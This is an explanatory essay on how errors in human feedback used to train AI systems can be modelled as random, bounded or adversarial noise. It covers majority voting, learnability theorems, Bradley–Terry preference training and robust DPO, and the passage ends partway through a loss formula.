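# Whether human feedback errors behave like random, bounded or adversarial noise

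## Human judgments as noisy labels, and the models of their errors

Developers use human judgments to train AI systems. People rate outputs, choose between pairs of outputs and correct mistakes, and a training procedure turns each judgment into a label for the case judged. Some labels are wrong, and researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a machine can infer from examples, call these wrong labels noise. They distinguish noise by whether errors are equally likely on every case, vary in likelihood but stay within a limit on each case, or occur wherever an adversary would choose to put them. The guarantees that can be proved for a learning algorithm differ greatly between these kinds of noise, even when the share of wrong labels is the same.

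The type of error matters for iterative correction, in which developers find a system's failures, have people label them, retrain the system and repeat the process. If labelling mistakes are random and independent, enough labels will average them out. But people tend to make more mistakes on cases that are hard to judge, and more labels may or may not help with those cases.

### How a judgment becomes a label, and when it is wrong

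Human judgments usually become a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard sequence, as described in *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), annotators compare two responses to a prompt or rate a single one. A separate reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers then tune the language model to earn high scores from it. A comparison yields one bit, which records the response that won. A rating yields a number or a yes or no. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts clicks and likes as ratings, since users of a product seldom stop to compare two answers. A correction contains a comparison, because the person who rewrites an answer has judged the original worse than the replacement. The training procedure receives the verdict without the rater's reasons or doubts.

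A label can be wrong only if a right answer exists apart from it. Pan and colleagues give each case an unobserved true preference and observed feedback that may differ from it. This easily fits their example of a user who wants something rescheduled for 10 AM. One reply does so, the other changes the time to 2 PM, and a rater who prefers the second has made a mistake. In their other example, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. Pan and colleagues assume a true preference here too, but that is a modelling decision, and another developer could reasonably hold that raters on both sides are right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise separately from preference ambiguity, where one user likes a detailed answer, another finds it too long, and there may be no single correct choice.

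Sometimes an annotator has no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They class such responses as non-attitudes, answers from people who hold no opinion. They also note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, so even a perfectly consistent rater can be answering a different question from the one the developer intended.

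An error rate has to be defined against a standard, which can be a fact, an explicit instruction, or perhaps the verdict a careful expert would reach with plenty of time. Where people dispute the standard, changing it changes which labels are wrong, and no theorem about noise can determine which standard to adopt.

### Random, bounded and adversarial noise

Given a standard, the error rate η(x) is the probability that a rater from the developer's pool judges case x incorrectly. The noise models differ in how they constrain η(x).

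The simplest model, random classification noise, gives every label the same independent probability η of being wrong. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates it with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Some searches miss a smuggler's contraband, and others find contraband that somebody else hid in an ordinary traveller's bag. The model requires η to be below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they are still informative but wrong more often than right.

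Under bounded noise, also known as Massart noise, labels still flip independently, but each case x has its own flip probability η(x), which cannot exceed a fixed limit below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, motivates the model with human experts, who find some cases harder to label than others.

Adversarial noise is limited only in total, with no limit on individual cases. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) describes a version in which an adversary may corrupt a given fraction of the labels, including the most damaging ones, but cannot alter the cases themselves. This model is often called agnostic learning, as in the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). In harsher models, the adversary replaces cases as well as labels.

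Each model includes the one before it as a special case. Random noise is bounded noise with the same η(x) for every case. Bounded noise with an average rate of 8% is, apart from sampling fluctuations, one of the error patterns available to an adversary who can corrupt 8% of the labels. That adversary could also choose 80 cases out of 1,000 and make every one of their labels wrong, which no bounded noise can do.

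The bounded model differs from the adversarial one in that the adversary cannot choose which labels it is able to change. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) show in *Classification Under Misspecification* that bounded noise amounts to an adversary controlling a random fraction of the examples. They give crowdsourcing as a natural case, where an agency assigns labelling work at random and some of the workers are malicious. If one worker in five is malicious and the rest make no mistakes, no case can have an error rate above 20%, whatever the malicious workers do. Diochnos's "malicious classification noise" is also bounded, despite its name, because chance decides which labels the adversary may change. The protection comes entirely from the random assignment, which does not prevent mistakes that most of the honest workers would make too.

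Such mistakes create a majority-wrong region, the set of cases where η(x) exceeds one half. Bounded noise rules out this region by definition, while adversarial noise limits only its size. If at most 8% of all labels can be wrong, the region must cover less than 16% of cases, because more than half the labels on each case in it are wrong.

Whether hard cases end up in this region depends on why they are hard. In a near tie, the two options are almost equally good, and a rater who cannot separate them guesses, which brings η(x) close to one half but gives no reason to expect it to rise above it. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in preference training, fits this case because the chance of preferring an answer rises smoothly with its advantage in quality. A hidden flaw, by contrast, makes one option much worse, but raters tend to miss it, and it may even make that option look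 better. In the customs example, a suitcase with a false bottom would pass most searches, so the smuggler carrying it would usually be recorded as "not a smuggler".

Class-conditional noise is a standard model that allows the majority to be wrong and is still manageable. It has one error rate for all good items and another for all bad ones. The usual condition, in Diochnos's account, is that the two rates sum to less than one, so either one may exceed one half. Suppose raters miss the flaw in 60% of flawed answers and report a flaw in 5% of sound ones. A large panel voting by majority will pass nearly every flawed answer. A developer who knew the two rates could instead reject any answer flagged by more than 20% of a large panel, and would nearly always be right. But this correction requires the error rate to be uniform within each class. If 97% of raters miss certain flaws, answers with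 those flaws will get fewer flags than sound ones, and no threshold will separate the two.

### Fresh and persistent errors

The rate η(x) describes a single answer. What a second answer adds depends on whether the error is fresh, meaning it may disappear when the question is repeated, or persistent, meaning it recurs. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, associate fresh errors with a group of people who each cast a vote, and persistent errors with a single person, who may repeat the same wrong answer however often they are asked. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) formalizes persistent errors with a model in which each comparison is wrong independently with probability below one half, and repeating a comparison always returns the first answer.

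A rater can make the same error every time even though the error varies across the pool of raters. Suppose 30% of raters always overlook a certain mistake and 70% always catch it. Asking the same rater again adds no information, but a majority vote soon gives the right answer as more raters are added. If 70% overlook the mistake instead, adding raters from the same pool only reinforces the wrong answer.

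Jamieson and Nowak partly remedy persistent errors by asking neighbouring questions. If item k lies between items i and j in a ranking, then comparing i with k and k with j gives evidence about i and j. This method depends on the errors in these comparisons being largely independent. Systematic errors, which recur predictably on cases of a certain kind, violate that condition. For example, a rater who overvalues confident wording will overvalue it in the neighbouring comparisons too.

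### Three worlds with the same average error

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 900 easy and 100 hard, and three imaginary worlds in which the average rater is wrong 8% of the time. In world A, the error rate is 8% on every case, which is random noise. In world B, it is 4% on easy cases and 44% on hard ones, which is bounded noise with a limit of 44%. In world C, it is 2% on easy cases and 62% on hard ones. World C doesn't fit the bounded model, which requires an error rate below 50% on every case. Only the adversarial model, with a budget of 8%, covers world C, and it applies even if all the raters are doing their best.

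If several raters judge each case independently and the majority decides the verdict, the share of all cases the majority gets wrong changes as follows.

| Raters per case | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| 13 | under 0.01% | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 2.7% | 8.9% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| ever more | 0% | 0% | 10% |

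The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding independent jurors makes a majority vote more reliable if each juror is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves a version of the second case for repeated answers from a language model. When a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right one goes to zero as more answers are sampled. The majority vote's error rate in World C therefore settles at 10%, the share of hard cases, which is worse than relying on one rater.

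The majority vote in world B converges on the right answer, but slowly. With 25 raters, the vote on a hard case is still wrong about 27% of the time (89% in world C). Getting that below 5% takes roughly 185 raters, compared with three in world A. The gap between the error rate η and one half explains the difference. The chance of a wrong majority among r independent answers is at most exp(−2r(½ − η)²), by a standard inequality that *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) applies to repeated comparisons. The gap is 0.42 in world A and 0.06 on the hard cases of world B. Because it is seven times smaller in world B, guaranteeing the same maximum chance of error with this bound takes 49 times as many raters.

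World C has an awkward feature for anyone testing a labelling process: it improves before it gets worse. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses a formula that shows why. Going from 2n + 1 raters to 2n + 3 changes the chance of a wrong majority on a case by

K · [η(1 − η)]^(n+1) · (2η − 1),

where K is the number of ways to choose n + 1 raters out of 2n + 1. The last factor decides the direction: down if η is below one half, up if it is above. The factor in square brackets decides how long the change goes on. On the easy cases of world C it is about 0.02, so nearly all the benefit arrives with the first two extra raters, who remove 1.7 percentage points from the overall error. On the hard cases it is about 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. The same two raters add only 0.6 points there, but later ones keep adding. A developer who tried three raters per case,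 saw the error fall from 8% to 6.9% and ordered 25 would end up at 8.9%.

The same reversal can occur when the voters are language models. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derives it from a mixture of easy and difficult queries, and reports that the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. Liu constructs five populations of cases, each with a single-vote accuracy of exactly 75%. As votes accumulate, accuracy stays constant in one population, falls quickly in another, climbs slowly in a third, and changes direction in the other two.

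An average error rate does not identify the noise model. Agreement between raters doesn't either, and it can mislead. Two raters judging the same case disagree 14.7% of the time in world A, 11.8% in world B and 8.2% in world C, so the raters look most reliable in the one world where voting fails. A split of 62 to 38 on a hard case could mean that 38% of raters are wrong or that 62% are, and the votes alone don't show which. More generally, Pan and colleagues point out that case-by-case error rates usually can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, which is why their method requires a small set of labels known to be clean. Liu proves that several ratings per case, checked against the truth, determine how accurate a vote of up to that many raters will be, but they don't determine the accuracy of larger votes without further assumptions.

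The 8% also depends on which cases the raters see. It is a single rater's average error on the natural distribution, the questions people ordinarily encounter, of which one in ten is hard in this example. A trained system shows raters its own mixture of outputs, an induced distribution, which may contain more hard cases. If half the cases were hard, the average error would still be 8% in world A, but 24% in world B and 32% in world C.

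## Proofs about learning from a fixed set of labels

A learning algorithm fits one rule to all the labelled cases and applies it to new ones, whereas a majority vote settles each case separately. The theorems below assume that the developer collects the labels once and that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

Theorists measure a rule's error in two ways, and confusing them makes some results look much better than they are. Error against the truth is the share of cases the rule judges wrongly, and error against the labels is the share on which it disagrees with a rater. If raters are wrong 8% of the time, a perfect rule has an error of 0% against the truth and 8% against the labels. Many theorems use error against the labels, which developers can estimate from the data they have.

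### Random noise leaves the true rule with the best fit

Angluin and Laird analyse an obvious strategy: take a list of N candidate rules that includes the true one, and pick the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. Let d be the share of cases on which a candidate is wrong. It disagrees with a label either when the candidate is wrong and the label right, which happens at rate d(1 − η), or when the candidate is right and the label wrong, at rate (1 − d)η. The total is

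η + d(1 − 2η).

For the true rule d is zero, so its disagreement rate is η. If η is below one half, every other candidate has a higher rate, so the true rule still fits best, but noise multiplies its lead by 1 − 2η. Against a candidate that is wrong on 10% of cases, the lead is 10 percentage points with clean labels, 8.4 points when η is 8%, and 1.2 points when η is 44%.

A smaller lead takes more data to detect. When m examples are used to estimate a disagreement rate, chance moves the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so halving the lead quadruples the number of examples required. This is why the data requirement grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with clean labels, the factor is 1.4 at 8% noise and 69 at 44%. In full, the strategy needs at most

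m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples to find a rule with error below ε against the truth, except with probability δ. With a million candidates, a tolerated error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 22,000 labels at 8% noise and a little over a million at 44%.

The number of candidates matters little because the bound depends on its logarithm. For infinite families of rules, theorists replace the logarithm with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a bound that has a better dependence on ε but keeps the factor 1/(1 − 2η)², and shows that no method can improve on this bound significantly.

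The developer doesn't need to know η in advance. The true rule disagrees with the labels at rate η and every other rule disagrees more, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list estimates η. Angluin and Laird use this in a procedure that tries 1/4 as an upper limit on η, then 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, stopping once the data support the limit.

Searching the list is another matter. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for simple rules that require several features to be present at once, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every instance. Under random noise there is a way around this. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, considers algorithms that never look at individual examples and work only from estimated averages, such as the share of long answers that are good. Random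 noise distorts such a share predictably:

observed share = η + (1 − 2η) × true share.

If 70% of long answers are good and raters err 8% of the time (η = 0.08), the raters will call 66.8% of the answers good. Subtracting 0.08 and dividing by 0.84 recovers the 70%. The division also magnifies any sampling error, so the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² appears here too. When η is unknown, Kearns runs the algorithm with many possible values and keeps the resulting rule that agrees best with the labels.

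Any problem that a statistical-query algorithm can solve efficiently with clean labels therefore has an efficient solution under random noise. Kearns shows that such algorithms exist for practically every problem researchers could then solve efficiently. The notable exception is the parity function, which depends on whether an odd number of features from some hidden set are present.

### Bounded noise preserves the information but defeats the algorithms

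Kearns's correction depends on a single error rate. Suppose again that 70% of long answers are good, but the error rate can now vary from case to case, up to 44%. If raters make no mistakes on good answers and call 44% of the bad ones good, they will call 83% of all the answers good. If they instead make no mistakes on bad answers and call 44% of the good ones bad, they will call 39% good. The true share is the same in both cases, and no formula can recover it without knowing where the mistakes fall. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, point out that, for this reason, a statistical-query algorithm does not automatically tolerate bounded noise.

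The labels still contain enough information for a brute-force search to find the true rule, given enough data. On a case where a candidate rule is wrong, it disagrees with raters at rate 1 − η(x), while the true rule disagrees at rate η(x). The true rule's rate is lower by 1 − 2η(x), which is positive as long as η(x) stays below one half. In world B, where raters are wrong on 4% of easy cases and 44% of hard ones, a rule that is wrong on exactly the hard cases disagrees with 9.2% of labels, against 8% for the true rule. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, cite a bound of order d/ε² examples, where d is now the VC dimension, for getting within ε of the best possible error against the labels, which is the average of η(x).

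Thinking of bounded noise again as an adversary who controls a random fraction of the labels helps explain why efficient algorithms struggle. In world B, the adversary controls 44% of all labels. It flips all the labels it controls on hard cases, but only one in eleven of those on easy cases. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* that leaving some of these labels correct can break an algorithm designed for uniform noise, because the algorithm relies on errors that are no longer there. This can happen even though each label left alone adds correct information, which one might expect to make learning easier than under random noise at 44%.

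Much of the theory concerns halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. For decades, nobody had an efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces under bounded noise from an arbitrary distribution of cases. Nobody even knew whether an efficient algorithm could get its error down to 49% for a simpler family of rules with a noise limit of 1%.

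Diakonikolas and colleagues answered it in 2019 with an algorithm whose error against the labels is at most η + ε, where η is the noise limit. The usual approach to fitting a halfspace minimises a convex penalty, one with no false minima to get stuck in, over all the cases at once. They prove that under bounded noise no convex penalty used in this way guarantees a rule even slightly better than guessing. Their own algorithm uses one differently. For a candidate halfspace, the expected penalty on a case is

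(disagreement rate on that case − η) × distance from the boundary.

The true halfspace disagrees with raters at rate η(x), which never exceeds η, so its penalty is zero or negative everywhere. The halfspace with the lowest total penalty must therefore also have a total of zero or less. It may still do badly on many cases, but its disagreement rate must be about η or lower on some sizeable group of cases far from its boundary. The algorithm finds the cut-off distance for this group, uses the halfspace to label cases beyond it, and repeats the process on the remaining cases. The result is a list of halfspaces, each used to label its own region.

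The guarantee depends on the highest error rate on any case, while the best possible result is the average error rate. In world B, the guarantee is near 44%, although 8% is achievable in principle, both measured against the labels. The gap looks worse when measured against the truth, because a rule that only just meets the 44% guarantee could be wrong on almost 48% of cases, barely better than random guessing.

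A better algorithm probably can't close this gap in general. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that no efficient statistical-query algorithm for halfspaces can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even when the average error rate is close to zero. The fraction approaches one as η approaches one half, so the result is most discouraging for limits like 44%. Their proof covers most known techniques, but not all possible ones. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) extended the constant-fraction result to all polynomial-time algorithms when η is a small constant. They assume that Learning with Errors, the problem of telling noisy linear equations from random numbers, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

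These are worst-case results, proved by constructing deliberately awkward distributions of cases. Diakonikolas and Kane note that efficient algorithms reach the average error rate when the cases follow certain well-behaved distributions. Prompts and answers in a preference dataset probably fit neither description. A developer in world B shouldn't expect an error of 44%, but no general theorem guarantees a much lower one.

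### What a margin adds

A common simplification is to assume a margin, meaning that no case lies within some distance γ of the true boundary. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Chandrasekaran and colleagues independently published an efficient algorithm with the same bound that year. The best earlier algorithm needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³). For a margin γ of 0.1 and a tolerance ε of 5%, the first expression equals 40,000 and the second equals 80 million.

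With a margin, the number of examples needed under bounded noise now matches the best known figure for random noise. The algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the Perspectron, adjusts the weights after each example. It divides the adjustment by the example's distance from the current boundary plus γ, so examples near the boundary count for more, but γ limits how much any one of them can count. The error guarantee is still η + ε, however, so the gap between 44% and 8% remains. According to Diakonikolas and Zarifis, an algorithm with unlimited computing time could reach the average error rate with about 1/((1 − 2η)γ²ε) examples.

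A second result by Chandrasekaran and colleagues narrows that gap, and it suits near ties. It lets the ceiling on the error rate vary from case to case. The ceiling can approach one half near the boundary but cannot rise with distance from it, and the developer has to know the formula that relates the ceiling to distance. The error guarantee is then the average ceiling plus ε. If the hard cases in world B are near ties with a ceiling of 44%, and the easy ones are clear-cut with a ceiling of 4%, the guarantee improves from about 44% to about 8%. This requires more data, about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples.

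The guarantee assumes that hard cases are hard because they are close to the boundary. But a hidden flaw can put a case far from the boundary, where the formula allows few errors. If raters miss the flaw, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Adversarial noise

In agnostic learning, the adversary also chooses which labels to corrupt. The standard goal is to find a rule whose error rate on the labels is within ε of the best candidate rule's. Brute-force search achieves this given unlimited computing time. If the adversary corrupts 8% of labels, the true rule disagrees with 8% of them, so the best-fitting rule disagrees with at most 8%, and the two rules differ on at most 16% of cases.

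The 16% is not just slack in the argument, because an adversary who chooses which 8% of labels to flip can hide a 16% difference between two rules. Suppose the rules give opposite answers on 16% of cases and agree on the rest. Whichever rule is true, the adversary can flip half the labels on the disputed cases, which is exactly 8% of all labels. The labels on those cases then look like the same coin tosses under either rule.

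Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, examines how much damage this does. The damage is greatest when a single recurring case makes up the whole 16%. A rule that always gives the same answer must choose yes or no on that case, and will be wrong 16% of the time if the other rule is true. Answering at random reduces the error to 8% whichever rule is true. Blanc proves that, for any family with a finite VC dimension, randomised rules can always get within ε of the adversary's budget, measured against the truth. If no single case makes up much of the data, the developer can also fix the random answers in advance with little loss. This helps with preference data, where exact repeats are presumably rare, but an error of 8% still includes every case on which the rule is guessing.

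Computation is a bigger obstacle. According to a 2016 result by Amit Daniely, reported by Diakonikolas and Kane, efficient statistical-query algorithms for learning halfspaces under adversarial noise can't guarantee an error meaningfully below 50%, even when some halfspace fits the labels almost perfectly. When bounded noise gives each label at most an 8% chance of being wrong, an efficient algorithm can guarantee an error of about 8% against the labels, but if an adversary chooses where the same share of errors goes, the worst-case guarantee is no better than tossing a coin. If the cases follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, efficient algorithms can keep the error within a constant multiple of the best possible.

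*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two adversaries who can alter both a case and its label. One can corrupt only a random subset of the examples, while the other chooses which examples to corrupt after seeing all the data. Being able to choose makes little difference if an algorithm has to work for every distribution of cases. Any family of rules that is efficiently learnable against the first adversary is also learnable against the second, although the error guarantee rises from ε to roughly ε + η.

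If the distribution is fixed in advance, learning can be much harder when an adversary picks the corrupted examples than when they are picked at random. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct families of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately when the corrupted examples are random. When an adversary picks them, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy, even if the adversary's budget is a thousand times smaller. Assigning work to raters at random can therefore help a great deal.

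### No amount of data reveals a wrong majority

If the error rate η(x) exceeds one half on some cases, the true rule may no longer fit the labels best, even when the average error rate is below one half. Angluin and Laird give a small example with two kinds of case, where the correct label is yes for both. Raters mislabel 60% of the first kind, which makes up a tenth of the data, and 48% of the second. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that labels the first kind no and the second yes disagrees with only 47.2%.

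World C, where raters are wrong on 2% of easy cases and 62% of hard ones, behaves the same way. The true rule disagrees with 8% of labels, while a rule that is right on every easy case and wrong on every hard case disagrees with 5.6%. An algorithm that looks for the best fit would therefore become more likely to choose the wrong rule as it got more data.

No other algorithm can do better using only the labels, because the same labels could come from a mirror image of world C, in which the right answer on every hard case is reversed and everything else about the cases and the raters' answers is unchanged. For example, when the right judgment on a hard case in world C is "sound", 62% of raters wrongly say "flawed" and 38% say "sound". In the mirror world, raters give the same answers, but the right judgment is "flawed", so the 62% are right.

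Each label therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any set of labels and the output of any algorithm that processes them. Any verdict the algorithm reaches on a hard case is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates on the hard cases in the two worlds add up to 100%. Guessing keeps both rates at 50%, and no algorithm can get both lower. The argument holds for any number of labels, for algorithms that choose which cases to ask about, and for panels of any size, as long as the raters come from the same pool.

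Raters in the mirror world have an average error rate of 5.6% and are wrong at most 38% of the time on any case, so the mirror world satisfies the bounded model. Given enough data, an algorithm that learns successfully there will get nearly every hard case right. That success guarantees that the same algorithm will get nearly every hard case wrong when trained on labels from world C.

The developer is worse off here than with the adversary who turned labels into coin tosses. There, the developer can at least see from the even split that the labels on those cases carry no information. In world C, the raters lean clearly to one side, and the developer cannot tell from the data whether they lean towards the truth or away from it. Angluin and Laird's method of estimating the noise would not help either, because it would give an error rate of 5.6%, which is correct for the mirror world but too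 low for world C.

To tell the worlds apart, the developer needs information that the labels don't contain. Assuming that η(x) stays below one half would rule out world C, but the assumption may be false. Knowledge about the true rule can also help. Suppose that raters check short sums reliably and usually get long ones wrong. A developer who knows that the same arithmetic applies to both can reject a rule under which addition changes for long sums. Similarly, Angluin and Laird remark that one could in principle recognise noise above one half on every case if the exact opposite of the true rule is not among the candidates. But a large neural network can represent both a rule and its opposite, so restricting the candidates in this way takes deliberate effort. The remaining option is to get some judgments from a source more reliable than the raters.

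### Gaikwad's query bound

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper on learning from human comparisons, analyses a similar pair of worlds and arrives at a more hopeful conclusion. A share α of cases is hard, and the two worlds have opposite right answers on them. In the first world, raters favour the truly better response with probability ½ + b. In the second, they favour it with probability ½ − b. Let γ be the value lost by acting on the wrong world's answers. Gaikwad proves that after n queries, any algorithm must still expect to lose at least

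(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4b · atanh(2b),

in one of the worlds. The bound shrinks rapidly as n grows, which suggests that enough queries would solve the problem.

A learning algorithm cannot use the labels to tell the two worlds apart, because each label is equally likely in both. Suppose response P is better than response Q in the first world, and raters choose P with probability ½ + b. In the second world Q is better, but raters choose it with probability only ½ − b, so they again choose P with probability ½ + b. Gaikwad's proof allows each query on a hard case to provide up to κ units of evidence about which world is real, but the actual amount is zero.

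The bound is still true, since it is only a lower limit on the loss, but it is far too weak. Whichever response an algorithm prefers on a hard case is the worse one in one of the two worlds. The losses in the two worlds therefore add up to γ, and the larger is at least γ/2, however many queries the algorithm makes. With a tenth of cases hard and raters leaning 62 to 38, as in world C, the formula gives a minimum loss of about two millionths of γ after 1,000 queries, when the correct minimum is still γ/2.

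Gaikwad also proposes a remedy, a flag that marks the hard cases. The algorithm would query only flagged cases and use a majority test to decide which world it is in. By Gaikwad's formula, about 1,600 queries would cut the expected loss to 1% of γ in the same example. But the test requires counting how often raters favoured the truly better response, which is possible only for someone who already knows which response is better. The algorithm can count only the votes for P and for Q, which follow the same distribution in both worlds, and the flag doesn't show which way the raters err.

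In another reading of the model, raters lean towards P in the first world and towards Q in the second. The labels then differ between the two worlds, and the majority test works. But raters are now mostly right in both worlds, so this is ordinary bounded noise with an error rate of ½ − b. The flag reduces the number of queries, but the model no longer includes the wrong majority that made the problem interesting.

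Some of the flags that Gaikwad suggests could come from the labels themselves, for instance by training two preference models on different parts of the data and marking the cases where they disagree. Such a flag would mark the same cases in world C and in its mirror image, so it could not distinguish the two. Gaikwad's proposal for measuring the raters' bias is more useful because it relies on "held out adjudicated comparisons", which are judgments that someone has checked independently. If raters err in the same direction on all the hard cases, one trusted judgment on a hard case is enough to identify the world. If the direction varies between kinds of case, the developer needs at least one trusted judgment for each kind, and a flag helps the developer choose which cases to check.

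## The error model built into preference training

Developers who train on comparisons have already chosen a noise model, whether or not they think of it as one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats as standard in RLHF, each response has a numerical reward, and the difference between two rewards determines how often raters pick the worse response. If the better response leads by a gap g, the flip probability is

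η = 1/(1 + e^g).

The error probability is one half at a tie and falls quickly as the gap widens, to 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Errors are therefore most common when the gap is small. The probability is below one half whenever two responses are unequal, so a large enough panel always ranks them correctly. The unit of the gap depends on how sensitive the raters are to differences in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* includes a noise scale for this, which the examples below set to 1.

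Training finds the rewards that, under the formula, make the recorded verdicts most likely. For a single pair with many votes, the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for one response to votes for the other. A vote of 56 to 44 gives a gap of 0.24, and 96 to 4 gives 3.2. The errors are useful here because raters who never erred would reveal which response was better but not by how much.

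### Near ties and the Tsybakov condition

Bradley–Terry noise is not bounded noise, because the flip probability comes arbitrarily close to one half on pairs with a small enough gap. For instance, it exceeds 44% whenever the gap is below 0.24.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, which turns each comparison into a halfspace problem. An efficient algorithm can learn to predict which of two new responses is better if the labels are error-free, but no algorithm can do so efficiently for every distribution of pairs if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proof uses a distribution that repeatedly presents one pair so nearly tied that the number of labels needed grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. However, it counts every wrong prediction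 equally, even though ranking a near tie wrongly does a developer almost no harm.

The Tsybakov condition replaces the fixed limit with a restriction on how many cases come close to one half. For every t between 0 and ½, the share of cases with η(x) ≥ ½ − t must be at most

A · t^(α/(1−α)),

where A is a constant and α, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger when near ties are rarer. With A = 2 and α = ½, at most 12% of cases can have an error rate of 44% or more, and at most 2% can have a rate of 49% or more. World C, where raters are wrong 62% of the time on a tenth of the cases, fails the condition for every A and every α above zero. As t shrinks, the permitted share goes to zero, but the share of cases above one half stays at 10%. The condition tolerates near ties but not a majority-wrong region.

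Ge and colleagues show that learning becomes efficient again when this condition holds and the features are reasonably spread out, although the number of labels can still grow steeply if α is small. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar condition to comparisons between the best response and its alternatives, and bounds the quality lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. Without the condition, reducing the squared error of the estimated rewards a hundredfold lowers the bound by a factor of 4.6. With it, the factor is 10 at α = ½ and approaches 100 as α approaches one.

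### Cheap errors and expensive ones

If a developer acts on one rater's choice between two responses, the expected loss is the gap in reward between them multiplied by the chance that the rater picks the worse one. Under the Bradley–Terry model this product stays small, because raters rarely err when the gap is large, and an error loses little when the gap is small.

| Gap | Chance of picking the worse response | Expected loss |
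|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.24 | 44% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 2.44 | 8% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The loss peaks at about 0.28, when the gap is about 1.28. Errors on near ties, where raters are wrong 44% of the time, therefore do less damage than errors on moderately clear cases, where raters are wrong 22% of the time.

An experiment by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, suggests this matters in training. They used labels showing which of two preferences was stronger, and trained language models to keep a wider gap on the stronger one. One version of the training data represented every comparison equally, while another was sampled at random and so included strong preferences more often. Models trained on the equal version predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately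 than the nearest baseline. They got more close calls right but did worse on clear ones, and models trained on the random version generated better responses. The preference strengths came from language models' scores, so the experiment shows the trade-off but not how human errors are distributed.

When a flaw is hard to spot, raters can often prefer the worse response even if the quality gap is large. Suppose a sound response is better than a flawed one by 5, but 62% of raters miss the flaw and prefer the flawed response. The expected loss is 5 × 0.62 = 3.1, about 90 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for that gap and 11 times the model's maximum for any gap. Fitting the model to these votes gives a gap of ln(0.38/0.62), or about −0.49, which wrongly rates the flawed response as slightly better. More votes only make this wrong estimate more precise.

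A flaw can do harm even when most raters catch it. If 30% miss it, the fitted reward gap has the right sign but is 0.85 instead of 5. A flawed response with an unrelated advantage worth 1 would then score higher than the sound one, even though its true reward is 4 lower.

### Correcting for one flip rate

Direct preference optimization (DPO) tunes a language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but uses the same Bradley–Terry formula. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add a second source of error to it. After a rater forms a preference, something such as a misclick reverses the recorded label with a probability f that is the same for every comparison. They replace the usual loss, the penalty that training minimises, with

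[(1 − f) × loss on the recorded label − f × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2f).

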